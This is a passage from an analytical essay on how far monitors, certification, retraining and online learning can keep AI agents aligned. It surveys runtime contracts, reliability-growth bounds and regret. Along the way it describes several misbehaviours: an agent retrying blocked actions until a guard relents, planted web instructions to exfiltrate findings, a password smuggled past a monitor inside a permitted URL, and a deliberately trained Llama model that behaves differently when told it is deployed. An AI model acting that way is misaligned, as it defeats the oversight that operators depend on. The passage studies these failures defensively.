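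Suppose 1 use in 10,000 is adversarial, half of those attempts succeed ($\sigma = 0.5$), and each success costs at least $1,000. The expected loss is then at least 5 cents per use, or $50,000 a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the guard's miss rate on ordinary traffic would not reduce this loss unless it also lowered $\sigma$. The bound applies to decidable policies too, since a guard for a simple rule can still have a bug that an adversary finds. Even without a hostile user, an agent can act as the adversary if it keeps revising a blocked action until the guard lets one through.

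Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement never to produce outputs with a certain meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the assumed adversary. They also warn that excessive blocking can do harm. For example, a security tool that blocks everything unfamiliar might withhold a warning its user needs, though they do not report an actual case.

### Stopping actions as they happen

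A detector that reads a script has to predict what the script will do. A *monitor* has an easier task because it sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. To enforce a ban on deleting backups, it stops the script when the next action would delete backups. It misses no forbidden action and never stops a script that would have complied with the ban. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor perfectly enforces any ban on named actions, although no detector can enforce the same ban perfectly by reading scripts in advance.

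The method works only if somebody has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. It also fails if the harm comes from what an action delivers. A monitor can recognise that an email is being sent, but whether the email contains a script that would delete the recipient's backups is the original undecidable question.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) develops this approach for agents that test websites for security weaknesses. An attack that is legitimate against a client's site is criminal against anyone else's, so a contract specifies the permitted targets, the permitted and forbidden kinds of action, a budget, and where findings may go. In the paper's example, an agent may make up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, may only read pages, and may report only to the operator's dashboard.

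During the test, a permitted page redirects the agent to a different company's domain, and the monitor blocks the next request. Another page contains planted instructions to send all findings to an outside address. If the agent complies, the monitor blocks that request too, whatever the agent's reason for making it, because the address is not on the list.

David and colleagues prove that no sequence of permitted actions can violate the contract, whatever the agent proposes, even if it is hostile or only pretending to be aligned. The record starts empty, which satisfies the contract, and the monitor allows an action only if the record would still satisfy the contract with that action added. The record therefore satisfies the contract at every step. They checked the core of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

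For the actions that such a contract covers, the miss rate in the residual-rate formula is zero and stays zero however the agent changes. This is the best result that output correction can achieve, but it holds only if every action passes through the monitor with an accurate description. In the example, the monitor's description of a request includes the site but not the full web address. An agent could therefore hide a stolen password in the address of an otherwise permitted request, where a hostile site could read it. David and colleagues exclude such hidden channels from their guarantee. They also correctly write that the framework "does not solve agent alignment", since the proof does not involve the agent's disposition.

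### Which parts of alignment a monitor can enforce

A ban on named actions, such as "never sends credentials to an unapproved address", is what computer scientists call a *safety property*. Once a run violates a safety property, nothing the program does later can put it right. A *liveness property*, such as "eventually answers every request", requires that something good eventually happens, so any run that has not yet satisfied it still could. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined liveness in 1985.

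Schneider later studied monitors whose only power is to stop a run. Khoury and Hallé (2018) report in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that he found these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must also be able to compute whether the run so far is forbidden, so decidability is again a limit. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker considered monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, which lets them enforce more properties. Such a monitor could hold back a payment until the agent has written a record of it, and then release both. With unlimited power to hold actions back, it can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties.

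Many of an agent's actions get a response from outside, which limits a monitor's power to hold them back until it has seen what the agent does next. A monitor cannot withhold an email, see how the agent handles the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because no reply comes until the email is sent. Khoury and Hallé therefore classify actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them. The more an agent deals with other people and systems, the fewer of its actions a monitor can safely hold back.

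Some things that people want from an aligned system pass this test and others do not.

| Requirement | What would prove a violation | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never sends credentials to an unapproved address | A single transfer | Block it, if the monitor sees every transfer and recognises credentials |
| Eventually answers every request | No finite run | Enforce a deadline instead |
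| Acts the same when unobserved | A difference between comparable runs | Little, since it sees one run at a time |
| Pursues the task in good faith | No finite run | Block listed acts that would usually show bad faith |

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a request that is still unanswered after an hour has definitely missed a one-hour deadline. The safety property is often an acceptable substitute. Good faith has no similar substitute because it is not a property of the run. Two agents can perform exactly the same actions, one because it wants to help and the other because it is waiting for a better opportunity. A detector can infer bad faith from conduct, as people do, but only probabilistically. Such inferences can reduce the number of failures, but they can never establish that the agent acts in good faith.

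Checking whether a system acts the same when unobserved means comparing at least two runs, one observed and one unobserved. Khoury and Hallé note that monitors cannot generally enforce policies of this type. An operator could in principle record both runs and compare them afterwards, but recording the unobserved run would mean observing it.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. System architecture should make a core set of firmly prohibited actions unavailable, while the model's dispositions and human oversight handle norms that are too open-ended to specify. This uses monitors where they work best, but the part of alignment that people find hardest to define still depends on the model.

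### What can be certified in advance

Enforcing a rule while a program runs is easier than certifying beforehand that the program will obey it. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs that may run and one for programs that may not. Every entry must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. For each of three rules, Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks could together cover every program.

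| Rule | Can certificates cover every violator? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Anyone can prove that a program breaks the first rule by stating the step at which it deletes the backups, but no finite record of good behaviour rules out a deletion at the next step. The rule about secrets is harder. If the two reports contain different words, the program has leaked something, but if one report stops early, an observer cannot tell whether that run has ended or is only slow. For the third rule, any finite record covers only finitely many requests, and an unanswered request might still get an answer.

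The gaps also include programs that are neither huge nor obscure. For any rulebook that makes no mistakes, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook does not certify. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying the program would make it unsafe, so a correct rulebook never does. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never performs the forbidden action.

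These results limit prevention as well as detection. An AI model is a program, so "it would never fail in any situation" is the kind of claim that no general method can certify. Developers do have the advantage of choosing what to build. As Amer and colleagues point out, undecidability does not prevent proofs about particular systems, and engineers have formally verified an operating-system kernel. A developer who can design a system around a proof needs only that proof, while a detector has to handle whatever the agent produces. Nobody has such a proof for the behaviour of a large language model in open-ended use.

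A gatekeeper can also work without classifying every program. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way. It rejects any program it cannot prove safe, which means it also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a crude list on very small models of programs. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

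Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules to make compliance visible. A finite observation can confirm that an agent "publishes a signed record before acting," but not that it "never acts improperly." An operator can gain certainty this way, but the new rule may be weaker, because an agent can publish a signed record and then do something its user never wanted.

### What behaviour reveals about disposition

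Even a perfect record of an agent's actions does not settle the fourth grade of convergence, because an aligned disposition also covers situations the agent has not met. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this as a theorem. Suppose testers observe a system in a finite set of situations, the system's behaviour can depend on cues that it is being tested, and two different underlying norms would produce the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. Then no analysis of the test results can determine which norm the system has. More tests of the same kind don't help, because both norms would produce the same results in those too.

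The proof takes only a few lines, because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The result's importance depends on whether such pairs of norms occur in practice. Santos-Grueiro gives a simulated example in which agents cross a grid with pools of lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the tests, but they are there half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it only when it sees the guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

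| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava only when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro then built a language model with the same flaw by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was deployed. On new prompts, it chose the intended label every time. But the switch depended on the exact wording of the instructions. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the statement about deployment, the model produced "comply" once in 1,440 attempts. A tester who had guessed the trigger but not its exact wording would almost certainly have missed the "comply" behaviour.

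This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, since Santos-Grueiro trained this one deliberately and used labels in place of real behaviour. The theorem also has a limit common to all reasoning from finite evidence, which is that the evidence alone can't single out one explanation. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measured points, yet engineers routinely extrapolate successfully because they have reasons to consider some curves more plausible. Someone who trusts an agent after testing it could likewise argue that a norm with a hidden exception is less plausible than one without. That argument is weaker for an agent that can recognise a test, because the exception can then apply exactly when the agent isn't being tested.

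Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that suggests a remedy. Let $I$ be the amount of information that everything the agent sees, including its tasks, gives away about whether it is in a test or in deployment. Let $V$ be the difference between its behaviour in the two settings, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If nothing distinguishes the tests from deployment, $I$ is zero and the agent's behaviour must be the same in both on average. Test results would then be a fair guide to the failure rate, and the only remaining question would be the statistical one of how many tests are enough. But even a leak of 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) allows the failure rates in testing and deployment to differ by 10 percentage points. To guarantee that the invented agent's failure rate in deployment is within 1 in 10,000 of its rate in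 testing, the leak would have to be below 5 billionths of a nat.

Even a perfectly disguised test would only estimate how often the agent fails in the situations it usually meets, and a fault triggered only by one rare sentence would barely change that estimate. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends adding evidence from inside the model, such as its internal representations. Two models that behave identically in every test may still differ internally, but researchers do not yet know which internal features indicate an aligned disposition and which merely accompany good behaviour in tests.

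## Repairing the system after each detected failure

Suppose engineers use the 99 failures that the invented agent's detector catches each day to repair the agent. To give correction its best chance, suppose also that the failures come from a fixed set of faults, that these faults do not change in response to the search for them, and that every repair works. Software engineers have studied this situation since the early 1970s under the name *reliability growth*, to predict how fast a program improves as its developers find and remove bugs.

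### A bound that falls with use

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit on how often such a system can still fail after a given amount of use. The modeled system starts with $N$ faults, each with a fixed rate $L$, the probability that it causes a failure on any one decision. When a fault causes a failure, somebody notices and removes it at once, without changing the other faults' rates.

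A fault of rate $L$ stays hidden through one decision with probability $1-L$, and through $t$ decisions with probability $(1-L)^t$, which is very close to $e^{-Lt}$ when $L$ is small. It can cause a failure on the next decision only if it is still there, so it contributes

$$c(L) = L\,e^{-Lt}$$

to the expected failure rate. Frequent faults contribute little because engineers have almost certainly removed them already, and rare faults contribute little because they seldom fail. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of $c$ is $(1-Lt)e^{-Lt}$, which is zero at $L = 1/t$, where the contribution is $1/(et)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so

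$$\text{expected failure rate after } t \text{ decisions} \le \frac{N}{et}.$$

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows that the bound also holds for separate tests, so it can be applied to a count of decisions.

With 100 faults and 1,000,000 decisions, the bound is about 3.7 failures per 100,000 decisions. The invented agent makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, so after one day its rate would fall from 100 failures a day to at most 37. The rate can equal the bound. If each fault causes one failure per million decisions, the 100 faults together produce the agent's 100 failures a day, and about 37 faults remain after the first day. The bound drops to 3.7 failures a day after ten days and to 0.37 after a hundred.

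Bishop and Bloomfield call the result surprising because it requires only an estimate of $N$, with no data on observed failures. However, the bound applies to the average failure rate. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) point out that a single fault with the worst possible rate survives in 37% of cases. The true failure rate is then nearly three times the bound, while in the other 63% of cases it is zero. Chance matters less when there are many faults. If there were 100 such faults, more than 47 of them would seldom survive.

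The 1996 paper compared the bound with real records. In three experimental programs with 31 known faults in total, most of the intervals between failures were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter, because a correction had introduced a new fault. A telephone exchange's reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, but appeared to drop when new sites came into service. The exchange was a loose test, because Bishop and Bloomfield had to guess its number of faults by adding 50% to the number already found.

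### What perfect repair would achieve

Under these assumptions, the failure rate is bounded and goes to zero. The total number of failures is also finite, because each fault causes one failure and is then removed. An agent with 100 faults therefore fails at most 100 times, provided that no failure ends the repair process. The bound on the rate does not guarantee a finite total by itself, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit.

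An aligned disposition is harder to reach. Every fault that the agent's normal work can trigger will eventually cause a failure and be repaired, but a fault whose trigger never comes up has a failure rate of zero and remains. Repair would produce an aligned disposition only if the agent's work eventually covered every relevant situation. The theory does not predict whether or when a particular fault will cause a failure.

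Prevention also lowers the bound. Because the bound is proportional to $N$, building the agent with half as many faults lowers it as much as doubling the agent's use. The gain is larger when there may be no fault at all. In the 2002 paper, a system with a 10% chance of containing a single fault has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. Suppose instead that the system must run for a hundred times as long as its testing lasted. If the fault is certain to be there at the start and has the failure rate that is worst for that period, the system may have only about a 5% chance of running without failure.

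### Failures that the detector misses

Now suppose that the detector catches each failure with probability $d$, and engineers repair a fault only after a caught failure. A fault of rate $L$ then survives $t$ decisions with probability $e^{-dLt}$. Its contribution, $Le^{-dLt}$, is largest at $L = 1/(dt)$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{N}{edt}.$$

Bishop and Bloomfield reached the equivalent result by counting how many failures engineers must see to identify a fault. If a detector catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles, so partial detection slows convergence but doesn't stop it.

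The total also stays finite, although this step and the ones that follow are not in Bishop and Bloomfield's papers. On average, a fault causes $1/d$ failures before the detector catches one, and $1/d - 1$ of these get through. With 100 faults and a 99% catch rate, about one failure gets through in the agent's lifetime. The same detector lets through about 3,650 in ten years if failures are blocked but faults are not repaired. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for its Claude Code classifier, the lifetime total with repair would be about 20.

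This calculation assumes that the detector has an independent chance of catching a fault each time the fault causes a failure. But a detector can also have a 17% miss rate because it always catches 83 of 100 equally frequent faults and never catches the other 17. Repair then removes the 83, and the remaining faults cause 17 failures a day for as long as the agent runs, compared with 20 missed failures over its lifetime in the first case with the same miss rate.

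Giving each fault $i$ its own catch probability $d_i$ covers both cases:

$$\text{expected failure rate} \le \frac{1}{et}\sum_{d_i>0}\frac{1}{d_i} \;+\; \sum_{d_j=0} L_j .$$

In the first sum, a fault the detector catches once in a thousand failures counts as much as a thousand faults it always catches. The second sum is a permanent floor on the failure rate. A single undetectable fault with a rate of one in ten million would cause a failure every ten days and reduce the whole result to the lowest grade, a bounded rate.

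A failure counts as detected here even if someone notices it only later. A user who discovers a missing file three weeks later can still report it, and engineers can still repair the fault. The floor on the failure rate comes from failures that nobody ever recognises, such as a slightly slanted summary that its reader believes.

### A change in the work

Bishop and Bloomfield's theory assumes that each fault causes failures at a fixed rate, which requires the mix of tasks to stay the same. If the agent alternates between kinds of work, they expect a short burst of failures whenever it starts a new kind, and they expect the bound to hold again once the agent has done every kind.

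Bishop calculates how large such a burst can be. His example is a program with a common opening section and two branches of equal length, with each section equally likely to contain a fault. In testing, 99% of runs take one branch and 1% take the other. If users then divide their runs evenly, the rarely tested branch runs fifty times as often, and the bound on the program's failure rate rises by a factor of 17. If the testers had divided their runs evenly, a later shift to 99% and 1% would not have raised the bound, because the expected increase in failures in one branch would equal the expected decrease in the other.

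This is distribution shift. If engineers keep removing faults under the new conditions, the bound eventually returns to $N/(et)$, but an agent whose tasks keep changing may never have enough time for that to happen.

### Repairs that introduce faults

A repair can fail to remove the fault, or remove it and create another. Littlewood writes in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996) that attempted fixes commonly introduce new faults. He adds that even after a perfect fix, engineers do not know how frequent the removed fault was, so they cannot tell how much they have gained.

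Let each repair introduce $r$ new faults on average. The original $N$ faults lead to $rN$ new ones, whose repairs lead to $r^2N$ more, and so on. When $r$ is below 1, the expected number of faults that ever exist is

$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots) = \frac{N}{1-r}.$$

Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, cites a finding that one in seven corrections was itself faulty. If each faulty correction added one fault, 100 original faults would become only about 117 in all. If repairs introduced an average of $r = 0.9$ new faults each, the total would be 1,000. At $r = 1$ the total would grow without limit, and if every repair replaced a fault with one that caused failures just as often, the failure rate would never fall.

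Bishop and Bloomfield are less worried about faulty repairs, because a fault introduced at time $t_c$ adds at most $1/(e(t-t_c))$ to the expected failure rate. Long after the repair, this bound is nearly the same as $1/(et)$. Their reasoning holds for an occasional bad repair, but not when repairs keep adding faults, because some faults are then always recent.

A count of faults also leaves out how often each one causes a failure. A repair might remove a fault that causes a failure once in a million decisions and introduce one that causes a failure once in a hundred. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the harm a bad fix can do to reliability is unbounded. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the system for a long time without a failure caused by that fix.

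Bev Littlewood and John Verrall's 1973 model accounts for this risk. Sommerville (2008), in *Reliability growth models*, contrasts it with Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model, in which every repair succeeds and lowers the failure rate by the same amount. In the Littlewood–Verrall model, the failure rate before the $i$-th failure, $\Lambda_i$, is drawn from a gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers) with mean $\alpha/\psi(i)$. The function $\psi$ rises with the number of repairs, so the rate falls on average, but a draw can be higher than the one before it.

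Setbacks can be common in this model. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\psi(i)$ proportional to $i$, the tenth repair has a 46% chance of making the system less reliable, although the average failure rate keeps falling. The average wait for the next failure is then proportional to the number of failures so far, so $i$ failures take a time roughly proportional to $i^2$. The failure rate therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which means that a hundred times as much use reduces it to a tenth.

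The failure rate tends to zero, but the total number of failures is infinite because no repair ever brings $\Lambda_i$ to zero. The Littlewood–Verrall model and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound give different answers about the third grade because only the bound assumes a finite number of faults.

### Rare faults

In 1984 Ed Adams published a study of the fault history of IBM's large software systems. Hatton reports that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, while a third caused failures so rarely that in practice they never did. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each produced an error about once in 5,000 years of execution. A company with 5,000 machines running continuously would see an error from each such fault about once a year.

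Suppose the invented agent again has 100 faults that together cause 100 failures a day, but some faults cause far more failures than others. Ten faults cause nine failures a day each, ten cause 0.9 each, ten cause 0.09 each, and so on through ten levels. As in the original bound, engineers notice every failure and repair the fault that caused it.

| Days of use | Most failures per day the bound allows | 100 equally frequent faults | 100 faults at ten levels of frequency |
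|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.37 | almost 0 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | almost 0 | 0.0046 |

When faults differ in how often they cause failures, the failure rate falls faster on the first day because the most frequent faults are repaired right away. After that, it falls only tenfold for each tenfold increase in use, because each such increase eliminates one more level of faults. After 1,000 days, the agent fails about once in seven months but still has 53 of its 100 faults.

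Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that large systems generally behave like the last column. Let $E(t)$ be the chance that test number $t$ fails and $N(t)$ the number of faults left. Each failure leads to one removal, so $N$ falls at the rate $E$. Using an argument borrowed from thermodynamics, they show that $E$ can never exceed $k/t$, where $k$ is less than the initial number of faults. They then argue that a large system stays close to this limit over a very wide range of $t$, so that

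$$E(t) \approx \frac{k}{t}, \qquad N(t) \approx N(0) - k\log t .$$

Each fault on its own would disappear exponentially, but a broad mixture of exponentials adds up to $k/t$. Brady and colleagues find that this agrees well with Adams's measurements. They also conclude that testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with passing the tests, which is their version of Murphy's law. In their experience, a new tester who takes over software that has already been tested often finds important bugs quite quickly, because the first tester reduced only the faults that came up in that tester's way of using it.

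The argument depends on the spread of fault rates, as the column for equally frequent faults shows. The evidence for a wide spread in ordinary software is fairly good. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) gives figures for seven versions of operating systems and other products from IBM and Stratus. In a typical one, about two thirds of the faults had rates between a twentieth of the middle value and 20 times it, a 400-fold range. The paper attributes this to the structure of programs. A piece of code deep inside a program runs only if a series of earlier branches all go the right way, so how often it runs is the product of many probabilities, and that product varies enormously from one piece of code to another. Allowing for the spread tightens the bound by a factor of two or three, but the bound still falls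 as $1/t$.

An agent's failures plausibly have a similar spread. One failure might occur only when a particular tool, an unusual file and an ambiguous instruction appear together.

Progress can be even slower while frequent faults remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command-and-control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time increased nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. By the 130th failure, the system had run for 70 times the expected time to the next one. If the assumptions behind Bishop and Bloomfield's bound held, this ratio could not exceed $N/e$, where $N$ is the initial number of faults, so the system must have started with at least 190 faults.

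A rate that falls as $1/t$ also may not reduce the number of failures a month for an operator whose business is growing. If the total number of decisions doubles every month, the failure rate per decision halves every month, and the number of failures a month stays the same. That number would be about three for the agent with ten levels of faults.

### Faults in a neural network

All of these results come from ordinary programs, in which a developer can usually point to the lines that need changing. In a neural network, a failure depends on many parameters, and the same parameters contribute to most of what the network does right. This difference weakens the theory less than one might expect, because Bishop and Bloomfield treat a fault as a region of inputs on which the system fails, and their mathematics does not depend on where the fault is in the code.

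Faults are hard to count because it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking might have a fault limited to gym bookings, a readiness to exploit any missing permission check, or a general disregard for people who are not its user. Whatever one repair removes counts as one fault, so $N$ depends on how well retraining generalises from the failures that engineers have caught.

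Narrow repairs reduce the failure rate much more slowly than broad ones. Suppose each of the 100 equally frequent faults is a family of 1,000 narrow ones, and each repair removes only the narrow one that failed. The agent still starts with 100 failures a day, but $N$ is 100,000. After 1,000 days of perfect detection and prompt repair, it would still fail about 37 times a day. If each repair removed a whole family, the rate would fall below one a day within a week. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and correction do not change the failure rate.

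Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, can produce narrow changes. For example, Santos-Grueiro's deliberately flawed Llama model hardly ever responded to its trigger once the wording changed. An equally narrow repair would cover the wording of the caught failure and little else. Engineers who want a repair to generalise can train the model on many variants of the failure.

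Estimating $N$ is harder too. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length, but neural networks have no obvious equivalent measure. The number of failures caught so far is a poor substitute, even for ordinary software. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. A likely explanation is that testers had tested those modules more thoroughly. Similarly, if an operator catches fewer failures each month, the agent may be improving or the detector may be getting worse.

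### Whether retraining is a local repair

The bound assumes that removing one fault leaves the rest unchanged. But retraining adjusts parameters that many tasks share, so it has side effects. It may remove related faults that have not yet caused a failure, which a bug fix in ordinary software rarely does. It may also create new faults. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can start to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Retraining can also violate the theory's requirement that faults stay passive, by changing how the model responds to the detector.

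Engineers can estimate $r$ by giving the model the same large set of tasks before and after a repair and counting the new faults. Brady and colleagues note that many software developers run automated tests after every change because the tests quickly expose new bugs in the parts they cover. For a language model, the tests have to extend well beyond the subject of the repair, because side effects may appear elsewhere.

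Testing would still miss rare faults. To have a 95% chance of triggering a new fault that occurs once in a million tasks, engineers need to run about three million representative tasks, and they need to repeat this after each retraining. The hypothetical agent completes that many tasks in three days. An operator who retrains daily would therefore learn about most rare side effects from the agent's users.

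### Replacing the model

Developers also replace their models. An upgrade to an ordinary program keeps most of the old code, and Bishop and Bloomfield treat the faults it adds like faults from a bad repair, which have less effect over time. A newly trained model may keep none of the old parameters. Its developers can reuse the record of past failures as training examples and tests, but $t$ goes back to zero, and the new model has its own faults.

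Suppose the operator replaces the invented agent every six months, each version starts with 100 equally frequent faults, and detection and repair are perfect. The failure rate falls almost to zero within each version. But each version causes about 100 failures before its faults are gone, so the agent averages about 200 failures a year for as long as the replacements continue. Repair therefore only bounds the failure rate across the series, even though each version causes a finite number of failures.

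If the first version has 100 faults and each new version starts with half as many as the last, the total stays below 200, however many versions follow. Repairing the old model cannot achieve this by itself. The developers have to use what they learned from its failures to build a new model with fewer faults from the start, which is prevention.

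## When a single failure cannot be undone

The bounds on repairing ordinary software assume that a program keeps meeting the same mix of tasks. *Online learning*, the branch of learning theory about systems that make decisions while they learn, offers a stronger guarantee for correction. Under the right conditions, a learner makes only a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs and whatever tasks it meets. This guarantee requires the learner to survive every mistake.

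### A limit on the number of mistakes

Suppose an agent has to decide repeatedly whether a proposed action is allowed. There are 2<sup>20</sup> candidate policies, a little over a million, and one of them is right. After each decision, somebody tells the agent whether it was correct.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses a simple method for this situation, the *halving algorithm*. The agent keeps a list of the policies that have been right on every decision so far. It follows the majority of them, then deletes those that turn out to be wrong. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so it deletes at least half the list. After $M$ mistakes, at most $2^{20-M}$ policies remain. The agent never deletes the right policy, so at least one always remains, and $M$ cannot exceed 20.

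The majority vote is essential. If the agent instead followed any single policy still on the list, each mistake might eliminate only that policy, and the agent could make more than a million mistakes before finding the right one (Sutherland and Hu, 2025, *Online Learning*).

Littlestone's bound holds even if an adversary chooses the questions and their order. It also holds when the agent updates its list only after mistakes, which makes the method a pure case of detection and repair. The number of failures is finite, but nobody can predict when they will happen. An agent could answer the same question correctly for ten years and make its next mistake on the first new one. The bound also doesn't guarantee an aligned disposition, because policies that differ only on questions nobody has asked all stay on the list.

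The guarantee holds only if someone reveals the mistakes. As with software faults, a kind of mistake the detector never reveals can recur without limit.

The list of candidates must also include the right policy and be short enough for the bound to be useful. A neural network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings, so the same argument gives a limit of 16 billion mistakes. At a million decisions a day, the agent could get every decision wrong for more than 40 years without exceeding that limit.

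The number of mistakes is bounded for some infinite lists but not for others. The *Littlestone dimension* of a list is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner. Sutherland and Hu give an example where it is infinite, which can be adapted to spending limits. Suppose an agent has to learn the most it can spend without asking its user, and this limit can be any number between $0 and $100. An adversary proposes a purchase at $50 and tells the agent that it decided wrongly, whatever it decided. The adversary then repeats this forever, each time at the midpoint of the remaining range. Some limit is always consistent with all the answers. If the limit had to be one of 10,000 whole-cent amounts, the halving algorithm would make at most 13 mistakes.

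### Low-stakes decisions

Counting mistakes gives a misspelt email the same weight as a deleted database. *Regret* instead measures the total value lost compared with an aligned system facing the same decisions. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used regret to describe situations where continued retraining should be enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters.

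Let $U_t(y)$ be the value to expect if the system outputs $y$ at decision $t$ and is aligned from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that the choice of $y$ can make, which is the most that one decision can lose. Finally, let $k$ be the delay before retraining, so that developers can train the system on everything up to decision $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$. The goal is to keep the total regret over $T$ decisions within a constant multiple of

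$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Christiano's argument starts by splitting the regret into single decisions. Imagine one history in which an aligned system makes every decision, another in which the actual system makes the first decision and the aligned system makes the rest, another in which the actual system makes the first two, and so on. Each history differs from the next in who makes one decision. Adding up the differences gives the total regret,

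$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the actual system's output and $y^*_t$ is the aligned system's. The long-term effects of each decision are already included in $U_t$. Developers can therefore keep the regret low by training the system to do well on each decision as it comes.

The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters a little after each decision. Small adjustments leave the system wrong for a long time, while large ones make it overreact to the latest case. With adjustments of size $\eta$ over $T$ decisions, the loss from slow correction is proportional to $1/\eta$ and the loss from overreaction is proportional to $\eta T$. Setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ minimizes the total, and both losses then grow as $\sqrt{T}$.

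Suppose the unit of value is $1,000, $\rho$ is 0.001, and $k$ is 1, so that no decision can lose more than $1 and retraining is immediate. Ignoring constants, the regret is at most 1 unit, or $1,000, over 1,000,000 decisions and at most 10 units over 100,000,000. The bound on the average loss per decision falls from a tenth of a cent to a hundredth. As the number of decisions grows, this average approaches zero, but there is no finite limit on the total loss.

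The argument makes distribution shift much less threatening. The agent may do badly for a while when its work changes, but each bad decision causes a loss of at most $\rho$, and developers can retrain the agent on difficult cases as they arise instead of having to anticipate them.

The delay matters more than the example suggests. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and its operator retrains it every night, $k$ is 1,000,000. The bound $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ then exceeds $\rho T$, the most the agent could lose, for the first million days. Treating each day as one large decision that can lose $\rho k$ gives a better bound. There are $T/k$ days, so the regret is at most about $\rho k\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}$. After 100 days, this bound is a tenth of the worst possible loss.

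Christiano describes several steps as heuristic. The $\sqrt{T}$ bound is a theorem only for convex losses, which have no false low points where training can get stuck, and neural network losses are not convex. He replies that failing to find the best model handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. The usual theorem also compares the learner with a fixed target, while the aligned system in his argument improves along with the actual one. He expects similar bounds to hold but says he would change his mind if experiments went against them.

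The largest assumption is that developers can compute $U_t$, which requires a correct objective. They cannot, since it may take years to learn whether a decision was good. Christiano aims only for doing as well as the aligned system in expectation, given what people know, and considers finding a good enough objective the main unsolved problem. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to something very bad. If every large change must happen in thousands of small steps that people cannot understand, things can deteriorate gradually without anyone correcting them.

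### When survival is a product

The low-stakes bound is informative only if $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than $V$, the total value at stake. With a million decisions and immediate retraining, each decision must put less than a thousandth of $V$ at risk. If one decision can lose everything, then $\rho = V$, and the bound is useless from the first decision. An operator can sometimes lower $\rho$ without changing the agent, for example with backups, spending caps or a waiting period before large payments. Where that is impossible, average loss is the wrong measure.

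Let $c_t$ be the probability that decision $t$ causes an irreversible failure, given that none has happened before. The probability of surviving $T$ decisions is a product,

$$S_T = (1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_T).$$

Suppose $c_t = 1/(t+1)$. The risk per decision tends to zero, but

$$S_T = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

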